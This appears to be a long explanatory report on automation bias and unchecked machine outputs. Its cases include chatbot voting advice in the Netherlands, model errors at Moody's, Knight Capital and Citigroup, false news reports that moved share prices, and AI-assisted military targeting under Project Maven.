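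Before the Netherlands' election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice of four chatbots. It gave them voter profiles built to fit the positions of particular parties and asked which party to vote for. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, whichever party the profile matched. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. Its test was well suited to finding this kind of error because each profile, unlike a real voter's opinions, had a known best match.

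None of these tests measured what people did with the answers, so they cannot show automation bias. There is very little evidence that wrong answers changed what voters did, and even less for election officials, whose only role in the 2024 test was to judge the answers. The Grok complaint was about how many people might have seen a false claim, and did not identify anyone who had acted on it.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In their experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. The experiments covered political issues rather than voting rules, where one wrong date can matter more than a generally good answer. A voter can check a date on the election office's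 website in about a minute, but has little reason to if the chatbot's answer looks complete.

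## 2006–2022: Wrong model outputs and unread warnings in banks and trading firms

A bank can lose its own money within minutes by acting on a wrong output, so it has a more immediate reason to check than an election office does. That incentive was not enough in three cases that regulators investigated. In 2007, staff at the rating agency Moody's found an error in their own model and left the inflated ratings in place. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff overlooked 97 emails about a fault. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click and sent $189 billion of mistaken sell orders to a trading program.

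### Moody's and the inflated ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and many investors use ratings in place of their own analysis. In the summer of 2006 Moody's began working out how to rate a new investment, the constant-proportion debt obligation (CPDO). According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), a CPDO was a company that sold notes to investors and put the proceeds into assets it could sell quickly. It earned extra income by selling insurance against defaults by the companies in a large index. The ten-year notes were designed to pay about two percentage points a year more than the standard interbank rate.

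Every six months the CPDO closed its insurance contracts and opened new ones, at a gain or loss that depended on how the price of insurance had moved. It insured far more debt than it had money to cover. If it raised $100 million and insured $1 billion of debt, a loss of 1% on the insured amount would cost investors 10% of their money. After a loss, it typically insured even more debt to try to win the money back. The safety of the notes depended heavily on assumptions about future insurance prices, which few buyers could test.

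Moody's had no model for such notes, so it built one. In September 2006 it gave the first CPDO its top grade, Aaa, and by the end of the year it had rated the notes of eleven more. A coding error raised the model's output for eleven of the twelve by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. A rating 3.5 notches below Aaa would fall between Aa3 and A1, which are still fairly safe grades, but investors would normally expect a higher return for accepting them. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion, and European banks had arranged them for sale in Europe.

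In 2012 an Australian federal judge ruled in a lawsuit over similar notes, which the competing agency Standard & Poor's had rated AAA. She found that local councils had relied on the rating when they bought the notes, and had lost most of their money. She also found that Standard & Poor's had taken a key figure for market volatility from the bank that created the notes without checking it.

In January 2007 an American investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst in New York looked for the reason and found the coding error. Comparing the two models was verification in the strict sense, because the bank's figures came from a separate system. Moody's corrected the error on 12 February but did not change the existing ratings.

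A committee of senior staff in Europe was responsible for those ratings. In January, one member had written to its chair, proposing to adjust other assumptions so that outsiders would not get even "a hint" of a bug in the model. On 27 April the committee voted against any downgrade. The notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have been hard to explain without admitting the error. Members also worried about bad publicity, investors who had relied on the ratings, and proving a competitor's criticism right. Moody's rules prohibited the committee from considering such things.

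When the committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, it cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The Financial Times revealed the error that May. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case, because it was unsure whether American law applied to decisions the committee had made in Europe.

There is little evidence that the committee over-relied on the model when it first issued the ratings. The output was wrong, but the SEC does not describe any contrary evidence the committee had before January 2007. Automation bias cannot explain the later decisions, because by then the members knew about the error. Investors, who could not inspect the model, were still relying on the wrong output.

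The investment firm AXA Rosenberg managed clients' money with a computer model. A coding error had disabled a component that managed risk, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. The SEC (2011) found that the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, learned of the error in June 2009 and told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. He told SEC staff in March 2010, after hearing that they were likely to inspect the firm, and clients found out a month later. The clients could see their returns, but could not tell from poor returns alone whether the model was faulty or the year was unlucky. The firm and its affiliates agreed to repay the $217 million that clients had lost and to pay a $25 million penalty.

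### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share indices, already down by more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An inquiry by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission focused on one investment firm's program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The firm had set it to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, with no limit on price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. A five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall. Others have disputed how much this program contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the futures market that day.

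The flash crash is a poor example of automation bias. People had chosen the trading programs' settings, but almost nobody was approving individual trades. The programs largely worked as intended, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another. At Knight and Citigroup, by contrast, staff received warnings or could see figures that contradicted what their systems were doing.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

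Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

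In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the marker would still switch on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
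|---|---|
| About 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system begins emailing staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 a.m. | It has sent 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, the eighth server starts sending child orders without limit, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS stays connected to the market; they remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then develop the same fault |
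| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders |

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted sales. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight merged with a rival the year after the fault.

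The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording may also not have sounded like a warning, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled. The SEC order suggests that the firm had never made anyone responsible for reading the emails, although the case is often described as one of ignored warnings, which implies that people read them and dismissed them.

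The screen that senior staff watched after the opening displayed positions but not the limits on them, so a viewer had to remember each limit. It sent no alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The account's total reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

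A simple comparison inside SMARS would have caught the error:

shares traded through child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS. The staff who removed the new code were probably acting on a reasonable guess, since recent changes often cause new faults. They had no written instructions on when to disconnect a failing system, and testing the guess on the live market made the damage worse.

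Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made much the same mistake in 1979. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance reviews did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, either. They mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked.

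Little of this is automation bias in the narrow sense, because staff saw that something was wrong soon after the market opened and tried to stop it. But they had left the router to run without an effective check, and the firm was responsible for that.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup case is much closer to the laboratory definition. On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. The tool for building the basket was not working, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British markets regulator.

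The trader then checked the basket's value. The field for this normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed had failed and the system had substituted −1:

58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000

The trader expected to see 58 million, saw it and continued. The minus sign may not have looked strange on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them. The number that seemed to confirm the entry was the same entry with a minus sign, so it was not an independent check. The Royal Majesty's officers had made a similar mistake when they checked the satellite position against a chart plotted from the same receiver.

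At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings. The trader could see 18 of them and had to scroll through about 40 screens to read the rest. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large British banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks, and did not have to read them first. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the system could not calculate it for lack of market data.

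The trader chose to override. A final window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading program | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading program | $189 billion |
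| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trading program limited the damage because it was set to spread the sales over the day and its own controls suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators wrote only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales, but the timing makes the connection hard to doubt.

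At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to look at another booking and saw a large and growing short position. This was independent evidence of the error, and the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two other teams should have noticed sooner. The staff who normally watched the firm's own orders were on leave, and a desk that usually dealt with clients was covering for them. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff instead rang colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

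The trader's decision meets all three conditions for automation bias. The value field was wrong, the same screen and two pop-ups contained evidence against it, and nobody would knowingly have sold $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, but many of the warnings concerned single orders above $50 million, so reading any one of those should have revealed the mistake. However, the mistake began with a person's typing error, which the software then appeared to confirm.

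### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, which sets in when most earlier warnings were trivial, helps explain why someone would override 711 warnings. The best evidence for it at Citigroup is an incident on the same desk in November 2020. A trader closed a similar pop-up, although its warning about price limits was accurate, and the trades went through too slowly. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

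Citigroup's auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. A firm that does not count overrides cannot easily tell which warnings are useless. Alarm fatigue is therefore a likely but unproven explanation for the 2022 override. The regulators did not publish how often the window appeared or what the trader was thinking, and the apparently correct value of 58 million alone could have reassured the trader.

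The habit can seem sensible to a trader and still be costly to the firm. The average benefit of reading a warning is

p × L − c,

where p is the chance that it signals a serious error, L is the loss that reading it would prevent and c is the cost of the time. Suppose one warning in 10,000 signals a $48 million loss. Reading each one is then worth $4,800 on average, far more than a few minutes of a trader's time. But a trader who sees 500 warnings a year would wait 20 years, on average, for the one that mattered. Until then, every warning the trader read would seem like a waste of time.

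Telling traders to be careful does little to change that experience. Removing trivial warnings raises p for those that remain, and showing the total value first lowers c. For orders that no trader could have a good reason to place, a hard block is better than a warning because it works whether or not anyone reads it. Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block until eleven days after the incident. A hard block also stops legitimate trades above its limit, so someone has to keep adjusting the limit. In March 2020, during the market turmoil of the pandemic, Citigroup raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed that change until after the mistaken sale.

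Fewer alerts can also mean that the alert system is broken. In 2021 a software bug at Citigroup switched off a control against duplicate orders and its notifications. Four months later the firm sent an exchange more than a million orders for one company's shares, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw no alert, and the exchange noticed the problem first. The staff had made the kind of omission error that Skitka measured in students, though unlike the students they had no accurate gauge to check.

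### Controls on orders, markets and models

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders exceeding preset financial limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when Knight's router failed. Its chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required certifying that the controls themselves complied. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule.

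Comparable European rules require limits on order price, value and volume, real-time monitoring, and a means of cancelling all outstanding orders at once. Citigroup had monitoring teams and many controls, but they did not work together. The two British regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) reports a further fine of almost €13 million from Germany's regulator, for a failure that Zawya links to the same incident. The fines totalled nearly twice what Citigroup lost on the trades.

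Trading halts apply to all traders rather than to one firm's orders. After the flash crash, American exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. Since 2013 they have used price bands based on each share's recent average price, with a five-minute pause if trading stays at the edge of the band. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Halts give people time to look for a cause, but only large price movements trigger them. Knight's errors coincided with moves of more than 10% in 37 shares, and the firm also built up unwanted positions in 117 others.

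In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued what has been the main American guidance on wrong models. It asks banks to have each model tested by people who did not build it, to compare its results with those of other models and with real outcomes, and to keep checking it while it is in use. A comparison of that kind exposed the error at Moody's, but the guidance was written for banks, so it did not cover rating agencies or independent investment managers. In 2010, Congress had required rating agencies to maintain effective internal controls over how they determine ratings.

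Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own model-risk principles for banks, which took effect in May 2024. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller American banks that they could adapt the 2011 guidance to their size and did not have to validate every model annually. The OCC presented this as part of a wider review, so the 2011 text may no longer apply unchanged in 2026.

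## 2008–2026: False reports that moved markets

On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost about three quarters of their value within minutes because traders mistook a six-year-old story about its bankruptcy for fresh news. These traders meant to sell but acted on wrong information, whereas Knight and Citigroup sent orders that nobody at either firm wanted.

A false report usually reaches a price in stages. Someone publishes it, software or a journalist passes it on, and traders or trading programs act on it. The price moves, someone with authority denies the report, and the price moves back. In the four cases below, people and machines failed to check at different stages:

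| Case | Where the error began | Who passed it on unchecked | Who traded on it | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines story, 2008 | A machine gave an old article a new date | A person at an investment newsletter | Unclear | None known |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Hackers posted a false report | People who retweeted it | Probably people first, then programs | Perhaps software that scores the words in news |
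| Pentagon image, 2023 | A person posted a fake photograph | People on social media | Unclear, possibly programs | Very probably made the image |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | A person misreported an interview | People at CNBC and Reuters | People, and probably programs | None known in making the claim |

### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

The Chicago Tribune had published the story of United Airlines' bankruptcy in December 2002. Late on Saturday 6 September 2008, a link to it appeared among the popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its news search, had not found the link when it visited 19 minutes earlier, so it followed it. In *Update on United Airlines story*, Google's own account, Cohen (2008) explains that the article had no dateline, so the crawler took the current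 date at the top of the page as the article's date.

The owner, Tribune Co., said it had found problems with Google's crawler months earlier and had asked Google to stop using it on Tribune's newspaper sites. Google denied receiving such a request, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008).

The story did no harm for about 33 hours. On Monday morning an employee of Income Securities Advisors, an investment newsletter, found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg terminals, the screens on which many traders read news. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what followed:

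| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The newsletter sends its summary | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The sharp fall begins | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| About 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

They put Bloomberg's first headline reporting United's denial at 11:16. The Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) puts it at 11:06, a minute before the halt. Either way, much of the rebound from $3 probably came before the denial, so some traders must have doubted the story or thought the price had fallen too far.

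The newsletter employee's mistake meets all three conditions for automation bias. The date was wrong. The article contained contrary evidence, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12. The employee would not have sent the story out as news knowing that the bankruptcy was six years old.

The traders are harder to judge, because waiting to check a true report would have cost them money. Let P be the share price if the report is false, L the price if it is true and X the price now. Selling at once pays, on average, if the probability that the report is true exceeds

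(P − X) / (P − L).

If P is $11.85 and L is $1, close to the 2002 price, selling at $11 made sense for a trader who thought the report was at least 8% likely to be true. Selling at $3 made sense only if the trader thought it was at least 82% likely. The first sellers could therefore reasonably act on a weak report, but those who sold near the bottom needed to be fairly sure it was true. The summary linked to the article, and anyone who read as far as the 97 cents would have had a strong reason to doubt the report.

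### The Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, in two minutes. It had recovered by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

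Two reporters exposed the hoax within about two and a quarter minutes. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) puts the first warning, from an AP journalist, at 1:10:02. Four seconds later, a correspondent tweeted from the White House basement that the account seemed to have been hacked.

AP's news wire offered an independent check even sooner. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the report never appeared on the wire, which other media use as their source. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) suggests that investors believed the tweet because of AP's reputation and the tick marking its account as verified. But the tick could show only that the account belonged to AP, not who was using it.

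Accounts differ on whether people or programs sold first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the fastest trading firms did not react for 15 seconds. Most of their programs respond within thousandths of a second, so he concluded that people made the first trades and that programs following the market then joined in. Several traders quoted in Dawn thought the selling was too fast for people. Some programs did read news by counting positive and negative words, and "explosions", "Obama" and "White House" were an alarming combination.

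Hunsader's timing is better evidence than the traders' explanation, because they inferred the cause from the speed alone. It does not rule out that some slower programs read the tweet. But if he is right, much of the selling came from programs that reacted only to other sales. Making news-reading software less likely to act on false reports would not have stopped those programs.

### The Pentagon image, 22 May 2023

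On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon spread on social media. It first appeared on Facebook, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) puts the first tweet at 10:06 and the market's fall at 10:10. One account that shared the picture looked like a Bloomberg news feed and had a verification tick, which anyone could buy by then.

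The Pentagon's protection force and the local fire department denied that there had been an explosion. The S&P 500 fell to 0.29% below its previous close and recovered within minutes. DW puts the fall at about $500 billion, which is far too high. If 0.3% of the index were worth $500 billion, the whole index would be worth about $167 trillion, several times the value of all American shares.

This is the only one of the four false reports that generative AI probably helped to make. It is still weak evidence of automation bias, because people who believed the picture took it for a photograph and were not relying on a machine's judgement about whether an explosion had happened. A program that sold because of the posts would be a better example. According to Deccan Herald, Pat O'Hare of the research firm Briefing.com thought trading machines had reacted to the posts, but he gave no trading data.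 He also said the fall was small for such serious news, perhaps because most traders doubted it or had not yet seen it.

### The tariff headline, 7 April 2025

Share prices were already falling on 7 April 2025 because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, whether the president would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces how this exchange became a report that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

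A small account called Hammer Capital seems to have posted the claim first, at about 10:11. "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated it a minute or two later. Euronews (2025) reports that the second post credited Reuters, which only published the claim several minutes later.

At about 10:15 an anchor on the business news channel CNBC read the claim aloud and said the channel would try to find its source. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC employee then put the claim in an on-screen banner, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters sent out an alert at about 10:19, citing CNBC. WTTW's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reports that Reuters formally withdrew the alert at 12:28 p.m.

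A trader who saw the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters might have counted three sources, but Reuters had relied on CNBC, and CNBC had apparently taken the claim from social media. Watching the interview would have been an independent check. CNBC's staff were trying to explain the rally, and the headline seemed to explain it, but the rally didn't confirm the headline, because prices would rise on such news whether it was true or false.

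Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8% in about half an hour, ending after the White House called the report "fake news". Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge* reports NBC's view that software that scans the news for trading signals had probably picked up the claim. There is much stronger evidence for the journalists' part in the error. Hammer Capital told NPR that it was sharing information from "trading desks", so some traders may also have heard the rumour before it reached X.

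Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the higher tariffs, though not for China. The headline had misreported Hassett, but people who bought shares because of it and held them until the announcement would probably have profited.

### Who loses before the correction

The sums in news reports, such as $134 billion for the AP tweet, are changes in the value of all shares, including those that nobody sold. An investor who held their shares through the ten minutes lost almost nothing. People who trade at the wrong price have lasting losses, and the people on the other side of those trades gain.

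Someone who sold 1,000 United shares at $3 and bought them back at $11.25 when trading resumed lost $8,250. Nasdaq let every trade between 10:55 and 11:08 stand and allowed no appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United’s shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). Investors who leave standing instructions to sell if a price falls below a set level can lose money this way without having seen the false report.

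Slower professional traders are exposed too. Many firms make money by posting offers to buy and sell, and when bad news breaks, their offers to buy at the old price become too generous. Baldauf and Mollner studied trading in Toronto after the AP tweet and found that faster brokers cancelled more of these offers in time, then did more of the trading at the new prices. They estimate that after the tweet, a faster broker's earnings from its offers rose by 79 Canadian cents a second relative to a slower broker's.

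The study values the shares at 1:10 p.m., just before the correction, but a slow firm that bought during the fall and held until 1:18 may have lost nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that speed helps when news arrives, but it does not establish who lost money overall from the hoax.

Markets recovered quickly from the AP tweet and the Pentagon image, which supports the view that they correct such errors on their own. The slower recovery of United's shares is the main evidence against that view. Carvalho and colleagues used the wider market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate what United's shares would have been worth without the false story. The actual price was still unusually low after three trading sessions and did not reach the estimated level until the seventh day. Four other large airlines, whose shares had fallen by 26% to 32% at their lowest, took about as long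 to recover.

The researchers tested several explanations for the delay, including difficulty trading the shares and the banking crisis, and found no support for any of them. Their estimate is limited because the model explained only about 40% of the variation in United's returns and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed a week later. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (2011) adds that a week is a long delay for a share price but probably too short to affect how companies invest.

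These cases are also a biased sample. The errors are known partly because, in each case, somebody could authoritatively deny the report on the same day. A false claim about a small company's sales or a distant mine might take weeks to disprove, and if nobody disproved it, it would not appear in a list of false reports.

### Do investors follow AI advice?

The four cases involved news, and experimenters have studied personal advice separately. In 2009 Dilek Önkal and colleagues gave people identical advice about future share prices and told them it came from either a human expert or a statistical method. People moved their forecasts further towards the advice when they thought a human had given it.

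In 2024 the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, published an experiment that found less resistance to machines. Participants decided how to invest an imaginary sum after receiving a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using AI. They followed the human and the AI about equally closely, and the human using AI most closely. If that result holds outside the experiment, an adviser who passes on a model's mistake may be more persuasive than the model alone.

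Neither result is evidence of automation bias without a measure of how good the advice was. The Canadian participants also were not risking their own money. An experiment closer to the United case would give professional analysts a false AI summary and the document that contradicts it, then count how many open the document.

### Many firms, one model

Regulators also worry that many firms will act on the same AI error at once. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and worsen a market shock. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, had raised a similar concern in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring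 such risks.

Suppose 20 firms each use a model that misreads 5% of headlines. On average, one firm misreads each headline, whether or not the firms share a model. If the models err independently, the chance that five or more firms misread the same headline is about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model in the same way, there is a 5% chance that they all misread it.

There is reasonable evidence that firms share suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of financial firms used AI and about a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. The top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named. But the survey covered many kinds of use, including fraud detection and customer service, so it is little help in estimating how many firms trade on the same model's output.

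ChatGPT outages provide more direct evidence. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during outages, especially in companies with recent news. This suggests that enough investors use a single service for its failure to affect trading. It does not show that they act on the service's wrong answers, which are much harder to notice than an outage.

By contrast, in an experiment at the Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game in which people often copy one another. The models relied more on their own information and copied the market less than people had, although they did copy when told to maximise profit. This is mildly reassuring about herding, but the regulators are concerned that programs will sell together because they all misread the same headline, which can happen even if they never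 copy one another.

Using different models would not remove that risk, because firms also share sources. A program that reads whole articles might have flagged the 97-cent share price in the United story. The AP tweet contained no such clue, so even a varied set of good models could have accepted it as true unless they checked it against another source, such as AP's own news wire.

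## 2017–2025: AI in military targeting, from Project Maven to Gaza

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense approved Project Maven, a programme that would use AI to search drone video for people, vehicles and buildings. Investors got a correction to the false Associated Press tweet within minutes, but officers who believe a wrong target report may never get one, because the people who could correct them are often dead or cannot reach them.

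### Where software enters the process

Armies divide targeting into steps, and they can use software at each of them:

| Step | What people have to do | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice something that might be a target | Mark objects in video or satellite images |
| Identify | Establish what or who it is | Compare it with known examples and give it a score |
| Vet | Check the identification against other intelligence and the law | Gather the relevant records on one screen |
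| Assess civilian harm | Estimate who else is nearby and what a weapon would do to them | Model the effects of different weapons |
| Approve | Accept or reject the strike | Rank targets and recommend a weapon |
| Strike | Fire | Send coordinates straight to an artillery battery |

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes software that describes a situation, software that predicts something (such as whether a person belongs to an armed group), and software that recommends an action. All three leave the decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone switches it on.

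An error made early in the targeting process is hard to detect later. By one estimate that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, intelligence staff do 85% to 90% of the work of targeting, so the commander who approves a strike mostly judges a file that others have prepared. If someone misidentified a building early on, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm will be based on the wrong building. The file will look consistent, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, but nothing in it will confirm the identification.

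### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Maven's founder, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, won approval with a $120,000 demonstration. A start-up had trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in drone video, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. The military had far more video than it could use. By 2019, its drones in the Middle East had recorded over four million hours, which would take 2,000 people a full working year to watch.

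Maven's first users, special forces in Somalia, received it at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human viewer had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong, so the operators' initial rejection was reasonable and not a case of algorithm aversion.

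In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against their company's part in Project Maven, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), and Google did not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map. Yellow boxes on the map mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. People often call both the platform and the recognition algorithms behind it "Maven".

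CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. From 2022 the corps used it to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, sending 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer described to Manson how quickly the approvals could go: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The quick approvals sound like automation bias but don't prove it, because the software may have been right each time.

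Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of Maven, said in 2025 the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a 20-person team using it had outperformed the roughly 2,000 people who did the same work for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. But he was describing what the system could do, and the military has not published how long its reviewers take.

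### How accurate Maven was

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to a summary in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian casualties, adds that the same drop can occur in deserts where weather abruptly changes the landscape.

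An accuracy of 60% could mean that Maven found 60% of the real targets in an area, or that 60% of the targets it suggested were real. If an area contains 100 tanks, a program that marks 60 of them and nothing else has missed 40 tanks but given the reviewer no false targets to catch. A program that marks 60 tanks and 40 tractors has given the reviewer 40 false targets to catch.

Whitworth claimed in May 2024 that his agency's models equalled or exceeded people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. His claim and the Pentagon figures may concern different models or conditions. The figures are the better evidence because they quantify performance and reflect badly on the department that collected them. But they reveal little about the models that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. They also compare software alone with people alone, so they do not show how well the two perform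 together.

A program's confidence rating can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Anyone who trusted that rating would have expected one error in every ten identifications, when there were more than seven. The general who disclosed the results blamed the training data.

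### Somalia: more strikes and more deaths

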